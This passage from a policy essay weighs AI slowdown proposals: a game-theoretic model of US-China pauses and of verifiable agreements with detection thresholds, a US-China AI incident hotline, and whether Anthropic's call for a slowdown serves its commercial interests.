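The risk cap and the rule about older models both make the leader's own AI safer, but they raise the worldwide risk because they slow the leader mostly near the end of takeoff, when the follower can catch up and develop highly dangerous models of its own. This is a serious problem for Amodei's speed limit if it applies only in America, although Gan's rule is not identical to his. A one-year pause at the start works almost as well without the rival's cooperation as with it. The objection about China is therefore strong against a long or badly timed slowdown but weak against a short early one.

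These results assume that the danger ends everywhere once either country finishes takeoff, for instance because its AI can defend against the other's. If each country must instead complete its own dangerous takeoff, a two-year pause in both still leaves a 79 percent chance of catastrophe. In that case, a careful leader also needs a way to make its rival more careful.

### Agreements that rivals can check

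Under an agreement with China, neither country would have to stay ahead while slowing down, but each would worry that the other was secretly continuing. In Gan's model, the leader has to discover a secret programme and restart its own before the follower catches up. It has 12 months if the secret programme begins at the start of the pause, 8.6 months if it begins one year in, and 5.7 months if it begins two years in. The time shrinks because chips keep accumulating, so a programme that begins later moves faster. The agreement therefore becomes more fragile even though the visible gap hasn't changed.

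Inspectors don't have to catch every violation. Gan gives each country a payoff of 2.5 if both keep the agreement, 3.2 if it cheats successfully and 1.0 if both race, which is also what a cheater gets when the other side finds out in time. If $q$ is the chance of being found out, cheating doesn't pay when

$$3.2(1-q) + 1.0q \le 2.5$$

This requires $q$ to be at least 32 percent. As the available time shrinks, inspectors have to work harder to reach that figure, and eventually monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth to either country.

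| Conditions | Last month in which the agreement can hold |
|---|---|
| Gan's main example | 18.9 |
| Restarting takes two months | 10.9 |
| Both countries do the same verified safety research | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| The follower is six months behind but has equal computing power | Never |

Plan A's pause lasts 60 months, much longer than any of these. It would need cheaper monitoring, stronger reasons to cooperate, or limits on new chips, which would make the catch-up time shrink more slowly. The dates are not forecasts, because Gan had no evidence for setting the payoffs. With a 32 percent chance of detection, a government that cheats anyway would escape detection about two times in three. Gan includes the cost of inspections but not the risk that they might reveal military secrets, a concern that helped defeat international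 control of the atomic bomb.

In September, the White House moved to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, a much smaller step that Amodei welcomes. A hotline could keep one country from mistaking the other's accident for an attack, and it gives officials practice in sharing information. But each government chooses what to report, so the hotline can't be used to verify a pause.

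### Whose interests a slowdown serves

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that a commercial race makes the risks worse, but doubts that the industry should regulate itself. Karpf points out that Anthropic was winning that race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei called for a slowdown. A rule that slows every company equally keeps the leader in front, so the leader has a commercial reason to want such a rule.

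That motive doesn't make the rule a bad one, since in Gan's model any rule that ends the race leaves the companies' relative positions unchanged. A better test is whether a company supports measures that go against its own interests. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Anthropic is moving more than 100 employees from building models to safety and security work, after moving dozens earlier. Amodei also wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws than Congress, and AI companies to stay liable for harm even when they comply with regulation. These positions are hard to explain as attempts to protect Anthropic's profits.

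The delay seems to have cost shareholders little. Ortutay reports that Anthropic's shares closed 15.9 percent higher on the day Amodei announced it. A single day's trading can't show why investors bought, but the rise doesn't support the idea that any company that slows down will see its share price fall. The rise is also consistent with investors expecting the delay to have little effect on the business.

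Some of Anthropic's critics also want a slowdown. On the day Anthropic's shares began trading, more than 100 people protested outside its headquarters, calling for a ban on recursive self-improvement. Days earlier, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety said that Anthropic was not a safe AI company. Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic is racing to superintelligence to set a good example, which pushes its competitors to race too. Amodei concedes that being ahead speeds up the whole field, and that a company can set an example without being in the lead.

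Karpf's deeper worry is that society entrusts too much power to Amodei. Several of the proposals could concentrate power further. The Accord's signatories will meet regularly to set standards, which may raise antitrust concerns, and a small group of companies could write standards that newcomers can't meet. During its waiting period, Anthropic can't use a new model to improve later ones, but it can use the model for other work while the public has nothing comparable. A long pause in releases would increase that advantage.

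If government makes the decision, officials who can block a training run could favour a friendly company or punish a critical one. Amodei wants a defined administrative process to prevent "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls". Lifland doubts that such a process can avoid disputed decisions, because nobody can yet measure the risks well, but still prefers it to letting companies judge themselves. Limiting the computing power used for research would leave officials less discretion than judging whether a model is safe, and outsiders could more easily check that the limit applied to everyone.
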